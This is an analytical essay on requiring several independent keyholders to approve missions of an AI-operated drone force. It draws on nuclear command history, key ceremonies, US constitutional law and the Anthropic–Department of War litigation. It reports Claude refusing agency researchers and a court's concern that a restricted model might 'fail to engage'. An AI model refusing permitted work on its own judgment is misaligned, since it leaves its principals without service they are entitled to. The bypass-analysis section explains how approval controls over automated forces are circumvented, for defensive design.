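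Britain relies on even less communication. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, British missile submarines carry the arming material in safes under the officers' control, along with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons. If the officers agree, they can fire without receiving anything from London. This lets Britain retaliate even if an attack destroys its leadership, but it leaves the final decision to people in one crew under one captain.

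Deputy keyholders outside the capital could hold reserve shares. Whoever can activate those shares can replace the normal approval policy with one that is easier to satisfy, so this power is as dangerous as the power to appoint keyholders. If the head of government held it alone, he could declare the committee unreachable and seek approval from more compliant deputies. Each of the three institutions should activate only its own deputies, in advance and for a fixed period. The reserve policy should cover missile defence and missions abroad, but never armed deployment at home.

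### Divided keys in use

The best-known key under divided control protects the internet's directory of names by letting computers distinguish genuine entries from forged ones. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the directory, has used this root key in public ceremonies since 2010. It set up two secure sites in the United States and chose seven volunteers from outside its staff for each. The volunteers hold physical keys to boxes containing smart cards, and any three of a site's seven cards can activate the machine that signs with the root key.

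This threshold controls the use of a machine that holds the whole signing key, so protecting the key also depends on safes, cameras, witnesses and a published script for each ceremony. The ceremonies normally take place four times a year, and each produces enough signatures for months. A government could copy this procedure for rare acts such as approving a new AI model, but not for 12 mandates a day.

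When the pandemic stopped travel in April 2020, volunteers sent their box keys to ICANN's staff, who used them while the volunteers watched by video. This kept the directory working, but it gave one organisation access to the cards. A military scheme is likely to face the same pressure in a crisis, so its designers should decide beforehand who may receive a keyholder's credentials and for which acts.

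A unanimous rule can fail, as an election run by professional cryptographers showed. In autumn 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an election for three directors and four officers. IACR (2025) had announced that it would use Helios, an electronic voting system whose results voters can verify. Each of the three election committee members held part of the key needed to decrypt the result. All three parts were required so that no two members could collude to read individual votes.

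According to the association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, one member irretrievably lost his part of the key. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the association had to annul the election. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, identified the member as Moti Yung, a prominent cryptographer. heise online's *WTF* remarked that the association had apparently considered collusion a much greater danger than locking itself out.

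DIGIT reported that the association ran the election again from 21 November to 20 December, with a two-of-three threshold and clearer written procedures. If each member has a 1 per cent chance of losing a key, decryption fails about 3 per cent of the time when it requires all three parts, but only about 0.03 per cent of the time when it requires two. The association accepted that the lower threshold would also let two members collude to read votes.

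A lost signing key would do less lasting damage to an AI force, because the keyholders could create a new one and resume issuing mandates once the drones had loaded it, which might take days. Losing the key to encrypted model weights is more like the failed election, because no new key will decrypt the old file. The state should therefore set a lower threshold for decrypting its stored weights than for authorizing missions, or keep extra shares in separate vaults. Loading the decrypted model onto drones would still require signatures from all three institutions.

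AI companies may adopt joint approval to protect their own model weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a preliminary draft of measures meant to withstand the most capable state attackers. The non-profit task force behind it wants leading AI laboratories to be able to reach SL5 (Security Level 5) by 2028 or 2029. The draft calls for dual authorization of critical operations involving the most sensitive models, and requires two people with the highest clearance to be present for unescorted access to the areas where these models run.

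The two-approver rule would make it harder for a single engineer to steal or sabotage a model, but it might not restrain a laboratory's management, since both approvers may work for the same chief executive.

Thiergart and colleagues also require connections between secure sites to pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. The same precaution would suit the keyholders of an AI force. If the head of government, the committee and the court all sign on the same model of device, one flaw could let a thief obtain all three keys, however many signatures the law requires.

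## Choosing who holds the keys

Three signing devices from three suppliers give little protection if one person can tell all three keyholders what to sign. The law should assign the keys to separate authorities, though few offices are fully independent of one another. A drafter can compare candidates by asking how much each depends on the person most likely to give a bad order.

### Testing for independence

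Six questions cover most of the ways to pressure a keyholder: who appoints, dismisses, pays, informs and protects this person, and what would this person lose by refusing? Dismissal usually matters more than appointment. A judge appointed by the head of government is freer to refuse him if he can't dismiss her.

It is easy to overlook who protects the keyholders. If a keyholder's bodyguards answer to the interior minister, the minister can have the keyholder detained with one telephone call. What a keyholder would lose by refusing also matters, because a person who would lose a career, a pension or their family's safety will usually sign.

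The answers for the invented state depend on its politics. Suppose the head of government's party holds five of the committee's nine seats, and he appointed four of the court's 12 judges. A panel of three of the 12 hears each request.

| Question | Head of government | Committee | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The legislature, after an election | Party leaders, including the head of government | The head of government, from a commission's shortlist |
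| Who dismisses? | The legislature | Party leaders | Nobody before retirement, except for proven misconduct |
| Who pays? | The treasury | The legislature, from its own budget | The treasury, from a budget the government proposes |
| Who informs? | The armed forces | The armed forces, unless it has its own analysts | Whoever files the request |
| Who protects? | The state security service | The legislature's own guards | The interior ministry's police |
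| What does refusing cost? | Little, since the request is usually his | A place on the committee, perhaps a seat | Promotion to a higher court |

The head of government's key is meant to stop generals, or the committee and the court together, from sending out the drones without him, but it does not check his own power.

The committee is less independent than it looks. The governing party holds five of its nine seats, so it can approve a mission abroad, which needs five votes, without the opposition. Armed deployment at home needs seven votes, including at least two from outside the party, but that protection disappears if the party wins seven seats at the next election. The law should require at least two votes from outside the governing parties, however many seats they hold. It should also bar party leaders from removing a member before the committee's term ends.

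The court is the best protected against dismissal, but its independence also depends on who chooses the judges. If the head of government or a friendly chief judge picks the three, they can all be his appointees. If the court draws the three by lot from the 12, the chance that at least two are his appointees is 52 in 220, or about 24 per cent. He could still withdraw a request and file it again to get a new draw. Five independent draws would give him a 74 per cent chance of at least one favourable panel, so the panel that hears a request must also hear any later version of it.

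The remaining weaknesses are easier to fix. The legislature can guarantee the court's budget for several years and give the judges guards who answer to the court. Barring judges from promotion for a few years after they leave the panel would remove one reward for signing.

### Commissars and the Thor missiles

The Red Army ran the longest trial of requiring a second signature on military orders. When the Bolsheviks created the army in 1918, they had to employ tens of thousands of the tsar's former officers, and they expected some to change sides. They attached a political commissar to each commander and declared that an order without the commissar's signature was invalid. By signing, the commissar vouched for the commander's loyalty but did not take responsibility for the quality of the plan.

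The Red Army began returning to single command in the mid-1920s, as it trained its own officers. Stalin restored the commissars' powers in May 1937, while he was purging the officer corps, and removed them in August 1940, after heavy losses in the war with Finland. He restored them again in July 1941, weeks after the German invasion, and abolished them in October 1942, during the battle of Stalingrad. From then on the political officer was the commander's deputy and could not block an order. The leadership seems to have most wanted commissars to countersign orders when it feared its officers, and to have given this up when it needed those officers to fight well.

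Mikhail Muravyov, who commanded the eastern front, mutinied in July 1918 despite the commissars, and local Bolsheviks had him killed within days. No later commander turned a large part of the army against the party, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the signature, because the secret police were also watching and Trotsky had ordered that officers' families be held responsible for treason.

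The drawbacks are clearer. A commander had to persuade a colleague who often knew little about war, and neither was fully responsible for the result. In the Crimea in 1942, Lev Mekhlis, the head of the army's political directorate, overrode the front's commander, and the Soviet side lost well over 100,000 men in a German offensive that May. This is an extreme case, because Mekhlis was Stalin's personal representative and had more power than an ordinary commissar. The commissars were also no obstacle to an order from Stalin, because they were independent only of the commanders and he could remove them all.

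Thor, an American nuclear missile based in England, came much closer to having separate authorities. The Royal Air Force operated 60 Thors from 1959 to 1963, while the warheads stayed in American custody. The two governments had agreed in 1958 to decide jointly on any launch. A British officer used one key to start the launch, and an American officer used another to arm the warhead. Neither government could dismiss or court-martial the other's officer.

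The arrangement kept Britain from using an American warhead alone and kept the United States from firing these missiles without British consent. Nobody is known to have tried either, so the keys were never seriously tested. They added little delay at the launch site, because the crew needed about 15 minutes to raise and fuel the missile anyway. The longer delay would have come while the British and American governments decided whether to fire, and an attack that cut off either government could have disabled the whole force. The people at each site also answered to two headquarters.

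In the 1980s Britain accepted American cruise missiles without a British key, relying on an understanding that the two governments would decide together whether to use them. Britain kept the right to be asked, but its officers had no way to enforce it. A single state can't easily copy the Thor arrangement, because the keyholders were independent of each other only because they served two sovereign governments. It might let an ally hold a key for joint missions abroad, but few legislatures would give a foreign government a veto over their own country's defence.

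### A second voice on nuclear use

The US president can order a nuclear strike alone, so reformers have proposed several people whose agreement could be required. In proposals from 2017 and 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman wanted the defense secretary to certify that the order was genuine and the attorney general to certify that it was lawful and within the president's authority. The president appoints both officials and can dismiss them. Wellerstein doubts that a legal check would block many orders, because the United States has long held that many uses of nuclear weapons are compatible with the laws of war.

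Lisbeth Gronlund, David Wright and Steve Fetter, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, proposed in 2018 that the next two people in the line of succession must consent to a president's order to use nuclear weapons. These are normally the vice president and the speaker of the House. The president cannot dismiss either of them, and the speaker may lead the opposing party. If the president could not reach them within a reasonable time, he could act alone. That exception makes sense when missiles are already incoming, but a leader planning to seize power at home would make them unreachable.

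Other proposals make Congress or its leaders the second party that must approve a strike, but only if the United States would be the first to use nuclear weapons. Representative Ron Dellums introduced a bill in 1972 that would have required Congress's prior authorization. In 1975 Jeremy Stone, then president of the Federation of American Scientists, suggested requiring a majority vote of about a dozen congressional leaders. The bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2017 would have required a declaration of war that expressly authorized the strike. They have reintroduced it since, but Congress has not enacted it.

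Wellerstein thinks no backer of these bills expects Congress ever to approve a first strike, so in practice they are bans. He also sees a gap in them, which is that a nuclear terrorist attack, or a single missile that a small state launched and that failed in flight, might free the president to retaliate on any scale without asking anyone. The 2017 bill widened this gap by making its exemption depend on the president's own finding that an enemy had struck first. A law on AI forces that exempts defence against invasion has the same gap if one person can declare that an invasion has begun.

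One old argument for a single decision-maker is that only one mind can be decisive. Wellerstein traces it to Plato's comparison of a state to a ship that needs one captain, and notes that Plato used the comparison to recommend dictatorship. Another argument is that civilians must control nuclear weapons. Wellerstein agrees, but answers that two civilians can share the decision. He thinks the present hope that a general would refuse a mad order itself threatens civilian control, and he asks people who rely on that hope why they would not write it into the rules.

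The best number of people is less clear. Members of a small group may talk each other into agreeing, while members of a large one may each leave the responsibility to the others. A second person may also be less cautious than the first. During the Cold War, presidents restrained their generals several times, and individual members of Congress have often been more warlike than the president.

A rule that requires approval from two offices can still leave the decision to one person if that person holds both. As Wellerstein understood the Chinese system in 2019, the heads of two committees had to approve nuclear use, but the same man headed both. Israel reportedly requires the prime minister and the defence minister to agree, and gives the second role to another minister when one person holds both offices. A joint-approval law should include the same provision for a substitute. In France, a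 senior officer on the president's own staff holds half the code, which protects better against an impostor or a thief than against misuse by the president.

### Whether a legislator or a judge may hold a key

The hypothetical law requires a legislative committee to approve every mission. In the United States, that requirement would probably be unconstitutional, for reasons that have little to do with armies.

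*INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned an immigration law that let the attorney general allow a deportable person to stay, but also let either house of Congress overturn that decision. The House used this power against Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa. The Supreme Court held that Congress can change the legal position of people outside Congress only by legislating, which means that both houses must pass a measure and present it to the president. Since a whole house can't overturn an executive decision by its own vote, a committee of nine almost certainly can't either.

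Congress can't get around this by giving the key to an officer it controls. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that let the comptroller general, who heads Congress's audit office, set spending cuts that the president had to carry out. The president appoints the comptroller general, but only Congress can begin a removal. The Court held that Congress may not give executive work to someone it can remove. Congress had never removed a comptroller general, but the Court thought the power to do so was enough to make the officer subservient.

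A third case, from 1991, is the closest to giving a congressional committee a key. Congress had handed Washington's airports to a regional authority on condition that a board of nine members of Congress could veto the authority's main decisions. The Court struck down the veto without deciding whether it was executive or legislative, because members of Congress cannot exercise executive power and Congress can exercise legislative power only by passing a law.

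Congress has kept writing requirements for committee approval into spending laws since *Chadha*, and agencies often comply because the same committees set their next budgets. The agencies' habit of complying would not restrain a president who planned to use drones against those committees.

Supporters of presidential power object more broadly that Article II makes the president commander in chief, so Congress can't make a military order depend on anyone else's consent, whether a legislator's, a judge's or a general's. Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in 1866, in a separate opinion most of the Court did not join, that Congress may not interfere with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns". The objection is strongest in a battle abroad or a sudden attack. The Court accepted in 1863 that a president must resist an attack without waiting for Congress.

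The main reply is that Article I lets Congress make rules for the armed forces and decide whether to buy the drones. Congress has often used such powers to limit what a president may do with troops. During a naval conflict with France, it authorized the seizure of American ships sailing to French ports, but the president's instructions also covered ships sailing from them. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a captain who had followed those instructions liable for damages. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 made it a crime to use the army to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress authorized it.

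Even the president's sole control of nuclear weapons has less legal support than people tend to assume. Wellerstein calls the constitutional argument for it flimsy. No statute sets out who may order nuclear use, and the Constitution does not make clear whether such an order falls under the president's authority as commander in chief or Congress's power over war.

Congress once gave federal judges a role much like holding a key. Under a 1792 law, the president could call out the militia against people resisting federal law only after a federal judge had notified him that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals. George Washington obtained this notice from Justice James Wilson in August 1794, before he sent troops against the Whiskey Rebellion in western Pennsylvania. Congress dropped the judge's role the next year, and no court ever ruled on it, but Washington had accepted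 that he needed a second authority's certification to use force at home.

Wilson certified a fact about conditions in Pennsylvania and did not approve a campaign plan. A modern rule would be safest if it required a judge to make the same kind of finding. Federal judges already approve search warrants after hearing only one side, and since 1978 a special court has approved secret surveillance in national security cases. But in *Gilligan v. Morgan* (1973), after Ohio guardsmen had shot students at Kent State University, the Supreme Court refused to let judges supervise how the Guard trained and armed its troops. Certifying that an armed rebellion exists in a named city resembles issuing a warrant, while approving a plan to hold two bridges in a foreign war looks much more like the supervision the Court refused to allow.

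Congress itself can turn a key only by passing a law. For armed deployment at home, a statute could keep the drones locked until both houses pass a joint resolution that names the area and the period. The president would still have to sign it, but he would normally have asked for it. Congress could not vote on 12 mandates a day, but it can act quickly when it has to. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor and voted to authorize force three days after the attacks of September 2001.

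Somebody would then have to turn the resolution into a signature that the drones accept. Giving this job to a clerk who only certifies the recorded vote might satisfy *Bowsher*, because the clerk makes no decision of his own, but no court has ruled on such an arrangement.

For missions abroad, the second American keyholder would probably have to come from the executive branch. The vice president is the obvious candidate because the president can't dismiss him, though the two usually ran together and share a party. Congress could create a new office and protect its holder from dismissal, but the Supreme Court has been cutting back such protections since 2020. A drafter would need to check the Court's latest removal decisions before relying on one.

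The hypothetical three-key law therefore couldn't become American law unchanged. A version with a good chance of surviving would ban armed deployment at home unless Congress passes a resolution allowing it. In emergencies when Congress can't meet, a judge's certificate might suffice. Most missions abroad would be left to executive branch officers.

### The AI developer as a keyholder

The company that trains the AI is also outside the chain of command, and it knows the model better than any committee. A 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US defense department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tested how much say a developer can keep. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of the facts and draws on emails between the two sides.

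The department had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that the people who wrote surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

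Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Hegseth was therefore prepared to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

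According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If that is right, the two sides were arguing less about any plan for these prohibited uses than about who should have the final say on them.

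Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The formal designations followed on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, wrote in an email to Amodei about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

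#### Whether Anthropic had a key

Michael wrote in a memo that Anthropic wanted an approval role in the operational decision chain. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

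A ban on a class of uses works like the target and area fields of a mandate, because both sides know the limit beforehand and nobody has to approve each mission. A telephone call for an exception would have given Anthropic a key, because the answer would have depended on the company's judgement at the time. By Michael's account, though, Anthropic would have held this key only for uses the contract otherwise prohibited.

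Anthropic had no technical way to block uses of Claude either. Undisputed evidence showed that it could not see what the department asked Claude, and could not change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. Its limits on use were contract terms, and to enforce them it would have had to learn of a breach from someone else and then go to court.

#### What the courts decided

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism and had denied it a fair procedure. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin saw no reason to think Anthropic would do so. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

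A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, under another statute, which refers to "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered it manipulation to train restrictions into Claude, whatever the motive. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported that they thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national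 security threat.

The judges also interpreted what seem to be the same two events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would breach its terms. Lin described refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and noted that Anthropic had helped fix the problem. She found that an unnamed executive had asked a question about the operation and that Amodei had then told the department he had no objection.

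The two rulings are more consistent about the technology than about the law. A developer can't stop a model already running on someone else's computers, but it shapes the behaviour of every replacement. If the hypothetical fleet got a new model each month, the developer would have 12 chances a year to add a refusal, or to remove one at the government's request.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive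 in three major cases since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, though this ruling does not bind the rest of the government.

#### For and against a private veto

The best argument for giving a developer a key is that it can refuse when everyone in government has a reason to agree. The president can't dismiss the developer's chief executive, and the developer knows how its model fails. Anthropic did refuse, at considerable risk to itself, when Congress had passed no law on either disputed use. Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials have backed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that its position strengthens the American lead in AI (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

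The same episode shows that a supplier does poorly on the rest of the independence test, because its customer pays it and can end the contract. This supplier's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the supplier gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Judge Lin protected it with a temporary order about a month after the ban and a final ruling in August, but the appeals court then upheld the parallel designation. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend that designation, partly because the country was in an active military conflict, which is when a keyholder is likely to need protection most.

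A developer also can't judge a mission without information about it. Forethought makes the same point about companies in general, whose government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. Giving the developer this information would mean sharing targets and plans with a private firm, and foreign spies would have another place to look for them.

The democratic objection is harder to answer. Voters can remove a government but not a company's board, and a firm with a veto could use it to win a better price or serve its owners' politics. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier makes operations uncertain when it reserves control over lawful military uses of essential technology. Soldiers might not know, for example, whether a company would consent to their air cover. Davidson and colleagues' worry about hidden loyalties also applies, because the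 people who train a model could be the ones planning to misuse it.

The government can also easily avoid the veto. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers, so if one company refuses, the government can do the same thing with another company's model. Only a law can set a limit that applies to the drones whichever model they run.

On balance, a state should not give the developer a signature on missions. It should legislate the kind of limits Anthropic wanted, so that they bind every supplier and voters can change them. The developer's knowledge is more useful when the keyholders approve a new model. Before they sign the software's digital fingerprint, the company could certify in writing what it tested the model to do, where the model failed and which uses it considers unsafe. The three institutions could still approve the model over the company's objections, but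 the committee and the court would have to read them first.

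## Checking whether the approval can be bypassed

Independent keyholders give little protection if someone can send out the drones without asking them. Even if the law requires three signatures, someone may be able to get the same result through a software update, an emergency clause or an ordinary infantry regiment. A reviewer has to work out who could bring about that result, whatever the rules say.

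### Finding the sufficient coalitions

A sufficient coalition is a set of parties that can make an act happen without anyone else's consent. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) sets out a method for finding such coalitions in automated systems. The preprint has not been peer reviewed. All three authors work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, the Chinese company that paid for the research and designed the system they analyse in most detail. They constructed the comparison cases themselves, so the cases can't show how common bypasses are. But the method is mostly careful bookkeeping that a reader can check by hand.

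The simplest example is a machine that produces digital signatures. Normally an operator sends a command and a controller decides whether the machine should obey it, so a signature needs both. But a maintenance team can install software that signs without the controller's approval, which lets the team produce a signature alone. Someone who checked only the normal process would wrongly conclude that a signature always needs two parties.

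Adapted to armed forces, the procedure has six steps:

1. Name the act by its result. "Armed machines surround the parliament" is better than "a drone receives a mandate", because it includes machines that never needed a mandate.
2. List every route to that result. Besides normal approval, include software updates, maintenance modes, replacement of keyholders, recovery of lost keys, emergency overrides and forces outside the scheme.
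3. For each route, write down every party whose choice it depends on. Count several offices as one party if the same person can instruct them, replace them or recover their keys.
4. Cross out any set of parties that contains another complete set. The sets that remain are the minimal sufficient coalitions.
5. Examine the smallest of them first, then any whose members are close allies.
6. Close the routes that need too few parties, and repeat the exercise after every change to the law, the software or the chain of command.

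The third step often changes the answer. In one case that Wu and colleagues constructed, a payment needs two of three approvers, but a single identity service can restore any approver's lost credentials. Whoever runs that service can approve payments as any of them, so the three approvers count as only one.

A check can also fail without anyone going around it if someone can change the rule it applies, supply everything it requires, or switch it off. Each weakness needs its own repair. A processor that nobody can reprogram still gives no independent protection if the defence ministry stores all three institutions' signing keys. The reviewer should also ask who keeps the records, because a ministry with the only log of refused mandates could delete the refusals.

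Wu and colleagues applied the method to their company's own signing device and found that the ordinary route needed five parties, including a user and an online service that each had to sign. But the computer connected to the device could replace the certificates used to check those two signatures, which reduced the number of parties needed to three. The computer still could not produce a signature alone. The finding is more believable because it is unfavorable to the company, but outsiders can't confirm it because the source code is unpublished.

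The method can't reveal a power that nobody has told the reviewer about. If no one can say who controls a maintenance mode, the reviewer should record that route as unresolved rather than assume it is closed.

### A ministry that needs no signatures

In the invented state, a drone unlocks its weapons only for a mandate signed by the head of government, the committee and the court. Suppose the defence ministry maintains the drones and alone can update the software that checks the signatures. Its officers also give the drones their orders.

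The ordinary route needs four parties, because the three keyholders must sign and the ministry must send the drones. The update route needs only the ministry, which could install software that accepts the ministry's signature alone. The fourth step of the procedure crosses out the set of four because it contains the ministry. This leaves the ministry as the only minimal sufficient coalition among these two routes, so the three signatures do not restrain it. If the head of government can replace the defence minister with a more obedient one, he can have the drones sent without the three institutions whose approval the law seems to require.

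The fix is to require the same approval for updates and changes of keyholder as for the most serious act they could make possible, armed deployment at home.

| Route | Who suffices before the repair | Who suffices after it |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | The three keyholders and the ministry | The same four |
| Update to the signature check | The ministry | The same four |
| New key for a keyholder | The ministry, if it runs the register of keys | The same four |
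| Emergency mandate | A commander, if he may declare the emergency | The three institutions' deputies and the ministry, and never for use at home |
| Armed drones without a lock | Whoever owns them | Whoever owns them, though illegally |
| Human troops | The head of government and enough willing soldiers | The same |

If the court loses its only key, it can't sign the request for a new one. Each institution should therefore keep a reserve key in a separate vault, under its own members' control.

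After the repair, the easiest remaining ways to bypass the approval use forces outside the scheme. The law can forbid unlocked drones, and auditors can look for them. Signature checks can't stop a regiment of human soldiers, but using one requires many people to cooperate, as the plotters in Seoul found.

The repair also slows urgent security fixes. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw that would let an enemy forge mandates. Before the repair, the ministry could have sent new software to the whole fleet within an hour. Now three institutions have to review the fix, and technicians have to install it by cable. With 40 technicians, the installation takes about a week, so a day of review adds little. With 400, it takes less than four hours, and the review becomes the main delay.

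The state can reduce the danger during that delay by letting one officer make the rules stricter but not looser. Wu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between changes that strengthen a check and changes that weaken it. The ministry could lock weapons, cancel a stolen key or shorten a mandate on its own authority, but it could not install new code. The keyholders could also approve in advance a fallback mode in which drones accept mandates only by cable at their base. An officer who feared forged radio messages could switch the fleet to that mode at once, and most missions could continue.

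Some changes that look stricter can weaken the approval requirement. Suppose the law requires seven-ninths of the active committee members to approve a deployment at home. If someone suspends the keys of the four opposition members, the requirement falls from seven of nine to four of five, and the governing party can meet it alone. The law should set the threshold as a share of all seats, including suspended and vacant ones. Restoring an older version of the software can also bring back a flaw that a later version fixed, so the keyholders should be able to retire old versions permanently.

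### How civilians lost custody of the bomb

The United States once relied on divided custody to keep nuclear weapons under civilian control. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held the weapons in peacetime, although the president could order it to hand them over. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, so the armed forces could hold the rest of a bomb without being able to cause a nuclear explosion.

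*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15*, a 1961 White House document, has a short history of nuclear weapons custody attached. The transfer to the military began in August 1950, when the government moved some non-nuclear parts to bases in Britain. In April 1951, during the Korean War, President Truman gave the military a small number of complete weapons. According to a history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, he feared that Chinese and Soviet forces were about to drive the United States out of Korea. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog says he decided this without first consulting the Atomic Energy Commission. By September 1952 he had agreed that the Defense Department would hold all the bombs kept abroad and any that it needed at home.

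Each transfer made the next one easier to justify. By 1953 the military had many non-nuclear parts that were useless without cores, so President Eisenhower authorized the transfer of an equal number of cores. In 1955 he told the commission to keep custody of some weapons at military bases. It did so from 1956 partly by naming military officers as its "custodians", which preserved its title but gave it little independent control. Another directive that year provided for the whole stockpile to pass to the military automatically in an emergency. A 1960 revision replaced the automatic transfer with one ordered by the Joint Chiefs of Staff or a higher authority. By then the president's directives left the commission less than 10 per cent of the stockpile.

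Belk thought that the commission was using the history to argue, rather badly, for keeping custody. The history's tone therefore calls for caution, but it gives exact dates for the directives and agreements. The 1946 law had allowed the president to transfer weapons from the beginning, so nobody had to break it. A reviewer of an AI force should treat the power to move drones or keys to another organisation as a separate way to bypass approval, and add up small transfers over several years.

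### Permission given in advance

Custody still left the decision to use nuclear weapons with the president, but Eisenhower also delegated some of that authority. He began in the mid-1950s with instructions for air defence, according to the National Security Archive (2001), a research group that obtains secret government documents. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that in 1957 he authorized senior commanders to retaliate if an attack came and the president could not respond. The National Security Archive's *FIRST DOCUMENTED EVIDENCE THAT U.S. PRESIDENTS PREDELEGATED NUCLEAR WEAPONS RELEASE AUTHORITY* (1998) dates his approval of the instructions for top commanders to late 1959. He probably gave the general authorization in 1957 and approved the detailed orders that put it into effect in 1959.

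Predelegation is permission given in advance for subordinates to act if their superiors can't be reached. It keeps retaliation possible after an attack that kills the president, but Eisenhower's government tried to limit it. A 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, required commanders to limit the size and number of weapons and the military targets to what was necessary, and to report any use to the president immediately. The National Security Archive concludes from documents released later that presidents accepted almost automatic nuclear use against incoming bombers but wanted to prevent impulsive use elsewhere.

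The weak point is the condition that activates the permission. According to a 1959 memo quoted by the Los Angeles Times, commanders could act only when there was clearly no time for the president, or someone empowered to act for him, to decide. If the telephone lines were down, the commander himself would have had to judge whether this condition was met, and he needed nobody else's approval for as long as he believed it was.

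The instructions were also secret. Specialists had long assumed they existed, but a reviewer who read only the public rules would have concluded that only the president could authorize nuclear use. A law on AI forces should make any advance permission void unless all the keyholders have signed it, and should forbid any mode in which the drones accept one without those signatures. The standing mandate for missile defence is a form of predelegation, so the same rule should apply to it.

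### The briefcase at Foros

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev from power while he was on holiday at Foros, in Crimea. Officers in a guesthouse about 100 metres from his house looked after his nuclear briefcase, a portable terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. At 16:32 on 18 August they lost nearly all their communications. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told the senior officer on duty that the link was supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004) translates the officers' testimony to the prosecutors.

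The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran the president's communications and controlled the gates of his residence, so the plotters did not need to break a code. The next day the General Staff ordered the briefcase officers back to Moscow. They erased the terminal's memory and left on the president's aircraft.

Two other people had briefcases. One was the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, who had joined the plot. The other was Mikhail Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, whose stance on the coup is less clear. Tsypkin counts him as a supporter. The Los Angeles Times' *CRISIS IN THE KREMLIN* (1991) did too, but the newspaper printed a correction the next day saying that nobody had established this.

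Accounts differ on whether one briefcase was enough to start a nuclear attack:

- O'Clery, in a book on the last day of the Soviet Union, writes that any one of the three could authorize a launch, although only the president could lawfully order it.
- Roald Sagdeyev, a former director of the Soviet space programme, told the Los Angeles Times that the chief of staff had to combine two sets of codes, held by the president and the defence minister.
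- Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal, testified that disconnecting it disabled the whole command system.
- Valentin Stepankov, the prosecutor who investigated the coup, concluded that the generals had not needed the president's briefcase at all, according to The Moscow Times' *WHOSE NUCLEAR BUTTON?*.

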